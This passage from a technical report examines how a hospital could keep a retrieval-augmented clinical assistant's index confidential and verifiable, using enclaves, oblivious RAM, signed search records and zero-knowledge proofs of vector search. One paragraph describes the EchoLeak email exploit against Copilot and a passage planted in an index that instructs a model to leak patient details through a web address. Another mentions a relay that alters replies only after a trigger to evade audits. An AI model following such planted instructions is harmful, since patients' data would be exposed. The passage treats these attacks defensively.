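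The table leaves out side channels, which are indirect signs, such as cache timing, that can in any of these layouts reveal what an enclave is doing.

The hospital should keep its index in enclave memory. *Onyx* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $1.20 per gigabyte per month for memory on Google's cloud with AMD's enclave technology, under a three-year commitment. At that price, the hospital's 4 GiB of embeddings would cost about $5 a month per replica, or $10 with room for two snapshots during changeovers. The texts and graph links would add to this, but not enough to change the choice.

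Disk storage becomes attractive with larger indexes. One index in the Onyx tests has 20 million embeddings and takes up 64 GB. Keeping it in memory would cost about $77 a month. Onyx stores it on a disk allocation that costs $6.75 a month and uses about 2.4 GB of memory, which brings the total to under $10. Processor time costs extra in both cases.

Keeping only the critical parts inside the enclave is an old idea. *HardIDX* (Fuhry, Hahn and colleagues, 2017) put only the search code in an SGX enclave and left the rest to untrusted software. Letting the operating system move enclave pages in and out of protected memory was a poor alternative on SGX because it slowed programs considerably (*EncDBDB*, 2020).

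If the store is separate from the service, the two have to attest to each other and exchange embeddings and passages over an encrypted connection. The store also has to sign the root it searched, so that a clinic can tell which index supplied the passages. Forough and colleagues describe a store that requires attestation for each retrieval as a natural design that nobody has built yet. Designers would still have to find an efficient way to attest each result without exposing the index, control access for many users, and make the design work with existing search software such as Faiss or pgvector.

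### What disk accesses reveal

Encryption hides what is on each page of a disk index but not which pages the enclave reads. A graph search about blood thinners reads different pages from one about antibiotics, and the provider can record both sequences of reads.

Rathee and colleagues review more than a decade of attacks on such records. One attack recovered about 85% of queries when the attacker knew only about ten beforehand. Most of the attacks were on keyword search, but a recent one uses the pages a graph search read to infer which embeddings the search fetched. An attacker who can also add documents to the index needs to add only a few, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of entries to track. For the hospital's million chunks, that could mean a few dozen documents, which is another reason to restrict who can supply them.

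Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides the access pattern by moving data around. The enclave divides the index into blocks and assigns each block to a random path through a tree of storage buckets. To read a block, it fetches one block from every bucket on that path, most of them dummies, and then assigns the wanted block to a new random path. Periodically, it reshuffles and re-encrypts part of the tree. The provider sees reads along random paths regardless of the question.

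Each useful read now requires several disk reads, so the Onyx search is designed to read as little as possible. It uses short codes in memory to choose its path through the graph. For each chunk it visits, it reads the links and a more precise code from disk, and it fetches full embeddings only for the best candidates. It makes the same number of reads for every question, because a varying number would also leak information.

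On an AMD EPYC 9554 processor with the enclave feature on, Onyx used one virtual processor to handle about 70 questions a second over the 20 million embeddings. Each question took 12 milliseconds, and Onyx found 90% of the true top ten. An earlier ORAM design, moved into an enclave for comparison, handled about 50 questions a second at about 160 milliseconds each, and needed at least four virtual processors and eight times the disk allocation. Rathee and colleagues compared Onyx only with other designs that hide disk accesses, so their results don't show how much slower it is than an ordinary disk index.

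Onyx covers only the embedding search, so the hospital would also have to hide its reads of the matching texts. Onyx's security proof excludes memory access patterns, cache timing, physical attacks and attacks on attestation. Keeping the index in memory avoids the disk leak but leaves these other risks.

### Checking on load or on each read

If the index fits in memory, the enclave can check the whole snapshot once. It has to copy the data into protected memory before hashing it. If it hashed the file on disk and read it again later, the provider could change pages in between.

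Reading and hashing can overlap, so the check takes about

time = size / min(disk speed, hashing speed)

The hospital's 4 GiB (4.29 GB) of embeddings would take 13 seconds to load at 330 MB a second, the read speed of the smaller disk allocation in the Onyx tests. Hashing them would take 4.3 seconds if a processor core hashes 1 GB a second, a speed assumed here rather than measured. The disk would be the bottleneck at any hashing speed above 330 MB a second. A 13-second delay hardly matters for an hourly update.

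If the index is on disk, the enclave can check each page as it reads it. Suppose each embedding fills one 4 KiB page and has its own leaf in the Merkle tree. The enclave loads all 2^20 leaf hashes (32 MiB) and checks them against the approved root, which takes about a tenth of a second. It then hashes every page it reads and compares the result with the stored leaf.

In some tests, Rathee and colleagues limited searches to 1,500 entries. A search of that size would read and hash at most 6.1 MB of the hospital's embeddings, adding about 6 milliseconds at the assumed speed. After about 700 such searches, the two methods would have hashed the same amount of data. A service that answers fewer questions than that per snapshot would hash less data by checking on read, though each user would wait slightly longer.

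When a page is missing or fails its check, the enclave must not skip it and should refuse to answer until it receives a good copy. If the enclave skipped such pages, the provider could corrupt selected ones to steer the search away from a drug warning, even though every passage returned would be genuine.

Authenticated encryption detects altered data, but it can't replace the comparison with the root. The provider could return a page from last week's snapshot, and if the hospital had reused the key, the page would decrypt without error. Onyx uses authenticated encryption and leaves protection against old data to another mechanism. The leaf hashes can protect the contents of a frozen snapshot, as long as the enclave computes them from the decrypted blocks. Hashes of the bytes on disk would soon stop matching anything the approvers signed, because ORAM keeps moving and re-encrypting the blocks.

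### Measured overheads

Chrapek and colleagues ran complete retrieval pipelines inside Intel TDX, including the Elasticsearch database that held the documents. They tested keyword search, keyword search with a second model that reorders the results, and search by embeddings. TDX slowed these pipelines by 6–7%. Fu and colleagues report an even smaller slowdown for EncChain, possibly because the model's running time makes up most of the total.

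| Test | Hardware | Corpus | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, Chrapek and colleagues | Intel Xeon 8580 with TDX | Size not given | Not spelled out | 6–7% slower |
| Whole service, Fu and colleagues | Alibaba Cloud with TDX | Size not given | Not spelled out | 0.3–1.5% more delay |
| Disk search, Rathee and colleagues | AMD EPYC 9554 with SEV-SNP | Up to 60 million embeddings | Best other ORAM design for each corpus | 2.3–4.5 times less delay |
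| Model only, Chrapek and colleagues | NVIDIA H100 | None | Similar cloud machine without protection | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Model only, Schambach and colleagues | Intel TDX with NVIDIA H200 | None | Ordinary virtual machine and GPU | 35–63% lower throughput |

The two GPU results differ widely, although both tests used small Llama models. Schambach and colleagues call EnclaveX's overhead negligible compared with a confidential virtual machine that already has the GPU's protection switched on. The 35–63% figure is the overhead of that protection compared with none. The serving software in the 35–63% test also stored the weights in a compact 8-bit format. This speeds up computation, so fixed overheads, such as encrypting transfers to the GPU, become a larger share of the total, which might explain part of the gap. The host processors and GPUs also differed, so the hospital should measure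 its own configuration before it buys.

In a RAG service, enclave protection will probably add more time to the model's work than to the search. Suppose a search takes 10 milliseconds and the model then writes 200 tokens (word fragments) at 10 milliseconds each. A 7% overhead adds less than a millisecond to the search. Schambach and colleagues found that protection raised the time per token by 35–74%, which would lengthen the two-second answer to between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds. The wait for the first token rose by a smaller percentage for longer prompts, 11% with 1,024 tokens of input compared with 38% with 32 tokens.

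An index too big for one processor's memory might have extra overhead that these retrieval tests may not show. When Chrapek and colleagues spread a model over two processors in one server, TDX's overhead rose from about 6–11% to 12–24%, partly because the hardware encrypts data moving between the processors. The hospital's index is small enough to avoid this.

### What existing designs leave uncovered

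*SoK: Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yaluhin, 2026) compares five families of protection: cryptographic computation, enclaves, fixed scrambling of data, added noise, and combinations of enclaves with scrambling. The review rates them on performance, usefulness of the output, and how well their assumptions about attackers fit real deployments. No family does well on more than two. Yaluhin also finds that no design keeps a pipeline confidential from query to answer, and that none of the enclave schemes it covers addresses the side channels to which it is most exposed.

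EncChain encrypts both the question and the answer and does everything between them inside TDX. It considers only two threats, unauthorised access and data theft, and doesn't discuss what the provider could infer from timing, memory accesses or disk accesses.

*C-FedRAG* (Addison, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) leaves a larger part of the pipeline outside the enclave. The system serves organisations that can't pool their documents. An enclave sends the question to each organisation, which searches its own index and returns passages. The enclave reorders these and passes the best eight to a model. On two sets of medical questions, the system answered 72.5% correctly on average, compared with 70.9% when one ordinary system held all the documents and 59.8% without retrieval. Addison and colleagues report no measurements of the enclave's overhead.

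Every organisation that receives a question in C-FedRAG can read it, and the enclave can't determine which version of an index an organisation searched. Extending snapshot approval to such a system would require each organisation to have its own approved root and an attested search program. *Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar design that can also send work to outside model providers. It assumes that the enclave hardware works correctly and places side channels out of scope.

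Forough and colleagues report in their survey that no deployed confidential-computing framework protects vector stores. Protection is possible, however, since Chrapek and colleagues ran a whole Elasticsearch database inside TDX. A hospital could do the same on rented hardware, but it would have to build the key release, root checks and signed results itself. The survey is based mainly on research papers, with vendors' documents used as background, so a buyer should check each product's current documentation before assuming that the survey's claim applies to it.

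### A secret corpus can still be a bad one

Suppose a hospital employee with access to the snapshot key prepares an index in which one dose is ten times too high, encrypts it correctly and uploads it. The key server releases the key because the enclave is running approved code, and the snapshot decrypts without error. The provider never sees the index's contents. Only the comparison with the approved root stops the enclave from loading the index, so the people who hold the encryption key shouldn't also control the approvers' signing keys.

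Approval also works without secrecy. If the corpus contained only published guidelines, the hospital could leave it unencrypted on a public server. Anyone could read it, but any change to it would change the root.

Forough and colleagues point out that an enclave keeps retrieved text from the provider but doesn't stop a model from revealing that text through its outputs or through tools it can use. They cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. An attacker could try the same thing by planting a passage in the hospital's index that instructs the model to put a patient's details into a web address and open it. The measured program should therefore give the model no general internet access and send answers only to the clinic that asked.

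## Proving that passages came from the approved snapshot

When the hospital's service returns passages to a clinic, the clinic may want to check that each passage belongs to the approved snapshot and that the agreed search selects these passages for the question. An inclusion proof for each passage establishes only the first, because a dishonest service can pick the wrong passages from a genuine snapshot.

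### Genuine passages, dishonest selection

Suppose the snapshot has only five chunks, and a clinician asks whether a patient on a blood thinner can take a common antibiotic. The service must return the two chunks most similar to the question. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance between the question's embedding q and a chunk's embedding v is 2 − 2 cos(q, v), so the most similar chunks are also the nearest.

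| Chunk | Cosine similarity | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| A: warning that the antibiotic makes the blood thinner dangerous | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| B: doses of the blood thinner | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| C: doses of the antibiotic | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| D: opening hours of the blood-thinner clinic | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| E: visitor parking | 0.11 | 1.78 |

A correct search returns A and B, but a dishonest service could return B and C instead, each with a valid inclusion proof. Although both texts are genuine and approved, the model never receives the warning in A and may answer that the combination is safe at the usual doses.

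If the leaves contain embeddings, the clinic can confirm that B and C score 0.84 and 0.79, but it can't tell whether a chunk it hasn't seen scores higher. With five chunks, the service could disclose every embedding and let the clinic rank them, but for the hospital's million chunks it would have to send 4 GiB and reveal most of a private corpus.

The clinic also can't treat a missing warning as evidence of fraud, because approximate search sometimes misses the best chunk. If the index had grouped A and C in one list and B, D and E in another, an honest search that opened only the second list would have returned B and D. A retrieval proof therefore has to show that the service ran a particular search, with fixed settings, on a fixed index. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) defines correctness relative to the index because two indexes over the same data can return different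 results.

### A signed record from the enclave

If the search runs inside an enclave, the measured program can sign a record of each search with its attested key:

record = Sign(H(s ‖ question), root, settings, H(passage_1), …, H(passage_k), nonce)

The clinic chooses the random salt s and sends it with the question, so that someone who later sees the record can't test guesses at what the clinician asked. To check a record, the clinic does the following:

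1. Confirm that the hardware report vouches for the signing key and that the measurement matches an approved search program.
2. Compare the root with an accepted manifest, and the settings with the agreed ones.
3. Recompute the hashes of its own question and the passages it received, and compare the nonce.

The clinic doesn't need inclusion proofs, because the program that compared the snapshot with its root also chose the passages. In the five-chunk example, the operator can't obtain a signature over B and C without changing the measured program or breaking the enclave's protection. If clinicians see only the finished prose, the program should also sign hashes of the prompt and the answer.

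For ten passages, the record takes up about half a kilobyte. Based on RAGtrap's signed records, signing it should add well under a millisecond, which is less than the small slowdown from running the search in an enclave. These estimates come from separate components because Forough and colleagues found no existing store that attests each retrieval. Qiu and colleagues point out that the service also has to keep every search inside the enclave, even if nobody ever audits one.

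The clinic has to trust the chip's maker, the certificates behind the report and the enclave's resistance to side channels. It also has to trust the search program, because if a bug makes the program skip a list, the enclave will still sign an accurate record of that faulty search.

Old records can also lose their value as evidence, because anyone who extracts the signing key next year could forge a record that appears to date from today. The hospital can limit this risk by computing a Merkle root over each day's records and registering it in a public log, which would expose a record added later.

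### Letting the client replay the search

A client that doesn't trust the hardware could repeat the relevant part of the search itself. A search of a graph index looks at only a small share of the chunks, so the service can send those chunks as evidence. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. The data owner puts each chunk's identifier, links and embedding in a Merkle leaf, then signs the Merkle root and the graph's starting point. For each question, the service sends every chunk whose distance from the question it computed, with Merkle proofs. The client checks the proofs and reruns the search on those chunks.

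This replay lets the client detect a suppressed passage. If the replay reaches B and B links to A, the client needs A's data to continue, and it rejects the result if the service left A out. But the evidence is large, at 77.61 MB per question for 999,000 text embeddings of 3,072 numbers each. Raw embeddings made up 93.1% of that, or nearly 5,900 embeddings at four bytes per number.

VIDA, the scheme that Zhou and colleagues propose, avoids sending them. It uses the identity

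|x − q|² = |x|² + |q|² − 2⟨x, q⟩

where ⟨x, q⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The client knows q, and the owner can put the length |x| in the tree in advance. That leaves the inner product for the service to prove. The tree contains a short commitment C_i to each embedding x_i, and the service sends a claimed inner product p_i for each. One proof covers them all, because both sides combine the claims using a number r that they derive by hashing the commitments and the claims:

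C = Σ r^i C_i, p = Σ r^i p_i

The service then proves that the embedding behind C has inner product p with q. It must make its claims before it learns r, so it has almost no chance of making two false claims cancel out. VIDA also arranges the Merkle tree to follow the graph's links, so chunks visited together share more of their proofs.

On a 40 Mbps connection, searches of the same 999,000 embeddings took 0.63 seconds with VIDA, including the client's checks. An earlier scheme that sends whole embeddings took 16.7 seconds, or 3.6 seconds when it used compressed codes to rule out distant candidates. Averaged over the test collections, VIDA took 5.5 times as long as the earlier scheme to prepare an index. Zhou and colleagues describe this preparation as a one-time step, but a hospital that rebuilds its index every hour would have to repeat it each time.

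VIDA is designed to protect clients from a dishonest service, and it assumes that clients are honest. The evidence reveals the identifiers of the chunks the search examined, the links of those it explored, and the lengths and inner products of the embeddings. Each inner product gives one linear equation in the entries of a chunk's embedding x, so a curious clinic could recover all 1,024 entries by asking 1,024 suitably chosen questions near that chunk. Because an embedding can reveal most of its text, VIDA suits published guidelines better than the hospital's internal protocols.

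### The search that V3DB proves

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation on secret data gave a stated result, without revealing the data. V3DB uses one to prove a search without disclosing which parts of the index the search touched. The verifier receives the public commitment com, the question's embedding q, the returned items and a proof of this statement:

There is a snapshot S with Commit(S) = com and Search(S, q) = (item_0, …, item_{k−1})

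"Search" means exactly these five steps, in which centroids, codes and codewords are the parts of the index that the commitment covers:

1. Compute the squared distance from q to every centroid.
2. Choose the lists with the nearest centroids.
3. For each chosen list, subtract its centroid from q, cut the result into M blocks, and make a table of the distances from each block to all K codewords.
4. For each slot in those lists, look up the M distances that its code refers to and add them. The total estimates the chunk's distance from the question.
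5. Return the items in the k slots with the smallest totals.

An ordinary program can loop 300 times over one list and 5,000 times over the next. A proof system of this kind instead works with a set of equations that its designers fix before anyone asks a question. Even a simple choice between two values x_0 and x_1 becomes a pair of equations,

b(b − 1) = 0, y = (1 − b)x_0 + b x_1

The first equation makes b either 0 or 1, and the second selects the value. Both values have to be computed, even though the search needs only one. Every list must also have the same number of slots, because the equations have to cover whichever lists the search opens.

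The flag f in each slot, which is 0 for padding, keeps V3DB's padded slots out of the results:

D = f d + (1 − f) d_max

Here d is the estimated distance and d_max is larger than any real distance. V3DB first moves entries out of lists that exceed a length limit, because otherwise the operator would have to pad every list to match the longest one. In the tests with a million embeddings, the index had 2^21 slots, so more than half were padding.

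### Checking an order without sorting

Steps 2 and 5 require the smallest values in a list, and sorting inside fixed equations takes many comparisons. V3DB lets the service sort the values outside the equations and supply the sorted list as part of its secret data. The equations then only have to check that the sorted list has the same entries as the original, that its first k entries are in order, and that no later entry is smaller than any of those k.

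In the five-chunk example, the squared distances multiplied by 100 are 18, 32, 42, 76 and 178. To compare two lists x and y, the equations use a number α derived by hashing values that the service has already fixed:

(α − x_1)(α − x_2)…(α − x_5) = (α − y_1)(α − y_2)…(α − y_5)

If the lists have the same entries, in any order, this holds for every α. If the entries differ, it holds for at most four values of α out of an enormous range.

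Suppose the service hides A, whose distance is 18, and returns B and C, whose distances are 32 and 42. If it leaves the 18 further down the list, the order check fails because 18 is smaller than 42. If it changes the 18 to 99, the products no longer match. V3DB also combines each distance with its item into a single number, so the service can't keep the distances and swap the texts.

The check needs one comparison for every slot after the first. In the largest test in which Qiu and colleagues tried both approaches, they scanned 8,192 slots for the best 128. The check takes 8,191 comparisons for that many slots, while sorting inside the equations would need about a million.

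Step 4 has a similar shortcut. The service supplies the table entries it looked up, and the equations check that each one is in the tables from step 3.

### What the proof costs

Qiu and colleagues compared this method with one that sorts and looks up entries inside the equations, on a server with 256 processor cores and 1 TiB of memory:

| Index | Lists opened | Ordinary equations | V3DB's method | Time to verify V3DB's proof |
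|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 slots | 16 of 256 | 2.85 s, 12.5 GiB | 0.79 s, 11.1 GiB | 7.6 ms |
| 65,536 slots | 64 of 512 | 527 s, 747 GiB | 24.2 s, 447 GiB | 10.8 ms |

The published paper and the earlier preprint give the same figures. The proofs were 144 kB and 249 kB. A third test opened a single list and returned one item. In that test, the new method was slightly slower than the ordinary one because there was almost nothing to sort.

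The number of slots affects proving time less than it appears to in the table. With 2^21 slots, V3DB took 6.4 seconds to prove a search that opened 8 of 1,024 lists. The 65,536-slot test took longer because it opened eight times as many lists and used longer embeddings, so it had far more distances to compute in step 3. Proving time also rises in jumps because the software rounds the size of the proof up to a power of two. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 lists increased the number of equations by 32% but doubled the time to 12.9 seconds.

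The test closest to the hospital's index used a million image descriptors of 960 numbers each. A proof took 13.4 seconds when the search opened 4 of 512 lists and 264 seconds when it opened 64 of 8,192.

Padding and rounding hardly affect accuracy, but the settings do. The first two rows below give the share of questions whose top ten results included the true nearest neighbour. The last row gives the share whose top ten included the one relevant passage.

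| Collection | Ordinary index, accurate settings | V3DB, accurate settings | V3DB, fast settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT1M, a million embeddings of 128 numbers | 74.6% | 74.6% | 67.5% |
| GIST1M, a million embeddings of 960 numbers | 25.9% | 26.3% | 18.7% |
| MS MARCO, 8.8 million text passages | 36.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The GIST1M results are poor even for the ordinary index, because it compresses each embedding of 960 numbers to an 8-byte code. The hospital could use longer codes, but step 4 would then take longer to prove. In the published paper, Qiu and colleagues give lower figures than in their preprint for the share of questions where the first result is the true nearest neighbour. On SIFT1M, the share fell from 50.3% to 32.9% for the ordinary index and from 50.4% to 33.2% for V3DB. V3DB's changes have little effect in either version.

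Building the index takes much longer. With the accurate settings, an ordinary index of GIST1M took 342 seconds to build, and a V3DB index took 4,543 seconds, or about 76 minutes. A hospital with hourly snapshots would still be building one version when the next was due to start. The fast settings took just under five minutes, which fits the hourly schedule, but they miss more relevant passages.

### Proofs for other kinds of index

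Graph indexes usually find more of the true neighbours than clustered ones, but searches of them are harder to prove because each step depends on what the search has just found. In *zkRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a proof for HNSW, a graph index. On a million embeddings of 128 numbers each, their software proved a typical search in 50 seconds using a single processor thread, which they say is more than 1,000 times faster than existing methods. According to Avramov and colleagues, zkRAG reveals how many steps the search took at each level of the graph.

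Atlas, their own system, hides these counts by giving every search the same number of steps. It joins the upper levels into one graph, so that moving down a level becomes an ordinary step along a link. At the bottom level, HNSW normally keeps two lists, one of the best chunks found so far and one of chunks still to explore. Atlas keeps only the first and marks each chunk once the search has explored it. Avramov and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as ordinary HNSW if the search has enough steps. A search that runs out of steps returns the best chunks it has found.

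Atlas also has to stop a service from hiding a chunk by claiming that the search had already seen it. For every chunk marked as seen, the service must show an earlier step where the chunk appeared. The proof also checks that no chunk appears more than once among those not marked as seen.

On SIFT1M, Atlas took 0.8 seconds to prove a search, and the client verified the 16.5 kB proof in 40 milliseconds. With 100 million embeddings, proving took 2.0 seconds. Proving time grows slowly with the size of the index because the operator prepares lookup tables for the whole index in advance, and the work for each proof depends on the length of the search. On the four collections with whole-number embeddings, limiting the number of steps so that 95% of searches would stay within the limit lowered the share of correct first results by less than one percentage point.

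A valid Atlas proof does not show that the graph was built well. If no link led to the warning about the antibiotic, every search would miss it, and every proof would still be valid. The hospital therefore needs an auditor to rebuild the graph, or an attested ingestion gate to build it, before anyone approves the root.

*VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simpler clustered design but stores full embeddings instead of short codes. Its search compares the question with every embedding in the lists it opens, which removes the error that V3DB's compression introduces. VERIF was up to 86.5 times faster and needed up to 99.1% less memory than the same search in Plonky2, the general proof software that V3DB also uses. Verification took 0.62 to 1.48 seconds, which someone waiting for an answer would notice.

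| System | Index | Embeddings tested | Time to prove one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB, Qiu and colleagues | Clusters with short codes | 1 million of 128 numbers | 6.4 s with fast settings, 29.2 s with accurate ones |
| zkRAG, Jiang and colleagues | HNSW graph | 1 million of 128 numbers | 50 s on one thread |
| Atlas, Avramov and colleagues | HNSW graph | 1 million of 128 numbers | 0.8 s |
| VERIF, Zhang and colleagues | Clusters with full embeddings | 32 million SIFT embeddings | 5.90 s |
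| VERIF, Zhang and colleagues | Clusters with full embeddings | 8 million of 768 numbers | 11.57 s |

These times aren't directly comparable, because Atlas ran on a processor with 96 cores, V3DB on a server with 256, and zkRAG on a single thread. The searches also differ in accuracy. Still, Atlas looks most promising for the hospital, because it proves searches of the type of index that many services already use within about a second. The hospital would first have to test it on embeddings of 1,024 numbers and measure how long the advance preparation takes for an hourly index.

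In all four systems, the service sees the question's embedding. *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriANN, a system that hides the embedding as well. VeriANN splits the work between two servers that compute on encrypted data, and neither learns the question unless they collude. The index sorts similar embeddings into the same buckets. The servers count how often each chunk appears in the question's buckets and return the identifiers with the highest counts. They also recompute the index's Merkle root as part of the encrypted computation, so the client only has to compare one hash with the published root.

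VeriANN answers in seconds on collections of about a million entries. For the hospital, speed may be less of an obstacle than the assumption that the two servers are independent. Two departments of the same hospital would not be convincingly independent, so another organisation would need to control the second server. Because VeriANN returns identifiers, a clinic would also need an inclusion proof linking each identifier to its text.

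### On demand or with every answer

V3DB makes a proof only when someone challenges a result. If the clinics ask 2,000 questions a day and each proof takes 13.4 seconds, proving every search would occupy a large server for about seven and a half hours a day. Proving a random 1% would take about four and a half minutes.

If clients challenge a random share p of results, a service that cheats on m of them is caught at least once with probability

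P = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 1%, a service that cuts 300 searches short to save money has a 95% chance of being caught, but one that suppresses a single warning for one patient has only a 1% chance. Proof on demand therefore works well against habitual cheating, and in disputes where the client can wait and any harm is reversible, but badly against a single targeted change that does irreversible harm.

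On-demand proof also depends on three arrangements:

- The service must sign each result when it returns it. Otherwise it could later deny having sent B and C, and prove the honest result instead.
- Clients must treat a refusal as a failed check, because V3DB can't force a service to produce a proof.
- The service must keep old snapshots for as long as clients may challenge them.

The storage is manageable. With 64-byte codes and 32-byte hashes of the texts, 2^21 slots take up 192 MiB, so 30 days of hourly snapshots need about 135 GiB. Legal erasure is harder to handle, because the service needs every slot in each list that an old search opened to prove that search. It can delete a patient's case report and keep the salted hash, but if it also deletes the code derived from the report's embedding, it can no longer prove any search that opened the list containing that code.

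A clinician who asks about a drug interaction may act on the answer within minutes, so a later audit comes too late to protect the patient. The same applies when software acts on the passages before anyone reads them. In both cases the client needs evidence it can check immediately, and an enclave's signed record is currently the kind that takes the least computation to produce.

The hospital could use both methods. The enclave would sign every search, and auditors would demand zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample and for disputed results. Auditors could then detect a failure of the enclave hardware by finding a signed result that the service can't prove. The enclave would have to run exactly the search that the proof describes, including V3DB's rounding of numbers to 16 bits. If it used a faster or more accurate search for everyday questions, honest results would sometimes fail the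 audit.

### What happens before and after the search

All these proofs start from the embedding q, not from the sentence the clinician typed. If the service computes q itself, it can embed "visitor parking" instead of the question about the antibiotic, then prove that it searched correctly for q. The clinic can prevent this by running the agreed embedding model on its own computer and sending the result. Rounding differences in the last bit between machines don't matter here, because the proof covers whichever q the clinic sent.

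A clinic that can't run the embedding model must either have the enclave run it or get a separate proof that the embedding was computed correctly. An outside auditor needs the query embedding q to check a proof, and q can reveal much of the question. The clinic should therefore choose an auditor it would trust with the questions themselves.

Many services rewrite a question before searching, or use a second model to reorder the results. A proof of the search alone covers neither step. Dropping the warning during reordering would have the same effect as hiding it from the search. An enclave's record can cover these steps if the measured program performs them.

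After the search, the service could still leave the proven passages out of the prompt or add an instruction to ignore them. If a measured program assembles the prompt and signs a hash of it, a clinic that receives the full prompt can check what the model was given. Avramov and colleagues suggest combining Atlas with a proof that a known model produced the answer. This would remove the need to trust the hardware but require much more computation than the search proof alone.

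Even then, the model may not use the passages it was given. Zeng and colleagues found that models often recognised a revised guideline without fully applying it. If the proven prompt contains the warning and the model still recommends the antibiotic, the answer is wrong even though both proofs are valid. The hospital can run the question again without the warning to see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the warning probably had little influence, although other passages may have led the model to the same conclusion.

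## What a verifier gains from the hash of an index it cannot read

The hospital's outside verifier receives a new 32-byte root hash of the index every hour but can't read the indexed documents. A sceptic could say that the verifier learns nothing from these hashes and should check only the enclave's code.

### The case against the bare hash

A harmful index has a root of the same length and the same random appearance as a sound one, and the enclave signs its report just as readily for either. Suppose that before seeing the root r, the verifier puts the chance that the index contains something harmful at p. By Bayes' rule, seeing the root changes this to

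P(harmful | r) = p × P(r | harmful) / P(r)

The verifier can't hash documents it doesn't have, so as far as it can tell, a harmful index is as likely to produce r as a sound one. The fraction therefore equals 1, and the estimate stays at p, as it would for the digest of a closed program.

When a verifier cannot read a closed program, experience with the program can partly make up for that. If clinics have used it for a year without trouble, its measurement identifies a program with a track record. The hospital's index has 8,760 roots a year, and each is in use for only about an hour, which is too short to establish a track record.

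Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the role of V3DB's commitment is "binding rather than endorsement". If an operator publishes a poor, outdated or manipulated snapshot and then searches it correctly, every proof is still valid.

The sceptic can also point to a working design that measures only code. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* measures a public guardrail, a program that checks what an AI agent receives and produces, and treats the agent as secret, unmeasured input. Users learn that the guardrail ran, regardless of which agent the developer loaded. An index could be treated as unmeasured input too.

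But a guardrail checks the agent's output, so knowing that it ran is useful whatever the agent is. The hospital's search program returns the nearest passages whether they are right or wrong, so knowing its code places no limit on what the model will read. Without a root, nothing would connect the running service to anything people later discover about the index. The sceptic is right about a single root in isolation. The verifier gains something only by comparing the root with something else, such as another root, an opened document or the signed finding of someone who has read the index.

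### What the comparisons add

Equal roots mean that two snapshots are identical, so the verifier can detect a change without reading the index. This is of little use for an index that is updated hourly, because the verifier expects a new root each time. It is more useful if the hospital publishes separate roots and a hash of its settings, because the verifier can then distinguish an unannounced change of embedding model from the usual changes to the texts. In either case, the root has to come from the measured program, not the operator.

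Clients can also check that they all get the same index. Qiu and colleagues list reasons why an operator might manipulate results, such as hiding unfavourable items about a sponsor. Such an operator would prefer to give a doctored index to small clinics and a clean one to a university hospital, whose pharmacologists might notice the changes. If every client requires a root from a shared log that accepts only one manifest per version, everyone gets the same index, and the most expert client helps protect the others. Without the log, each client sees only its own root, which looks normal.

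The operator could still plant a false passage that comes up only for questions experts rarely ask. Xie and colleagues describe a similar evasion, in which a dishonest relay alters replies only after a chosen trigger, such as a keyword or a certain number of requests. An auditor who sends a limited number of test requests sees only normal behaviour.

A root also makes a later audit possible. If a patient is harmed after a clinician follows the service's advice, an investigator with legal access can ask for the snapshot in use at the time, recompute its root and compare it with the one in the clinic's records. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes similar evidence for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications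 to the model. For each application, an enclave signs a record that links the submission, the model and the rubric to the resulting scores. If a rejected applicant appeals, an independent board can check that the agency used the rubric it had declared. The record doesn't show that the rubric is fair or the score correct, and Bicakci doesn't claim that it does. The hospital can offer the same evidence only if it has kept the snapshot and its salts.

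Some disputes concern only one passage. If a drug company complains that the service repeated a false claim about its product, the hospital can disclose the relevant chunk with its salt and inclusion proof and keep the rest of the corpus private. But if the hospital chooses which chunks to disclose, it can show one that supports its case and withhold another that contradicts it. The other side must therefore be able to name the chunk, for instance from the signed record of a search, and to count a refusal to disclose it against the hospital.

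A root is most useful for connecting someone else's inspection to the running service. Suppose a pharmacist whom the clinics trust reads a snapshot and signs its root. If a clinic finds the same root in the enclave's report, it knows that the service has loaded the index the pharmacist read. If the signature covered only "the hospital's index", the operator could load a different one. The clinic still has to trust the pharmacist's competence and independence, and the pharmacist's finding applies only to that root, which is out of date an hour later.

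An attested checker is a program that reads the private snapshot inside an enclave and signs its result together with the root. It can repeat an inspection every hour. This table compares it with other kinds of access. The last three columns assume that the hospital also logs the root.

| Verifier's question | Bare root | Logged root | Selective opening | Attested checker | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
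| Has the snapshot changed? | Can tell | Can tell | Can tell | Can tell | Can tell, and can see how |
| Do other clients get the same one? | Only by asking them | Can tell | Can tell | Can tell | Can tell |
| Did it contain this passage? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can tell if the hospital opens it | Only if the checker looks for it | Can tell |
| Is a withdrawn text gone? | Can't tell | Can't tell | For the exact text, with an absence proof | As far as the test recognises variants | As far as readers recognise variants |
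| Are the doses right? | Can't tell | Can't tell | For opened chunks, with the original guideline | As far as the test can judge | As far as experts can judge |
| Did the answer use only this index? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |

Even full access to the snapshot doesn't help with the last question, because the answer depends on the program that searches it.

### When the threat of an audit deters cheating

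The prospect of an audit can prevent cheating if the operator expects to lose more than it would gain. Let G be the gain, a the chance of an audit, d the chance that the auditor recognises the cheating in the genuine snapshot, and F the penalty. Cheating doesn't pay if

a × d × F > G

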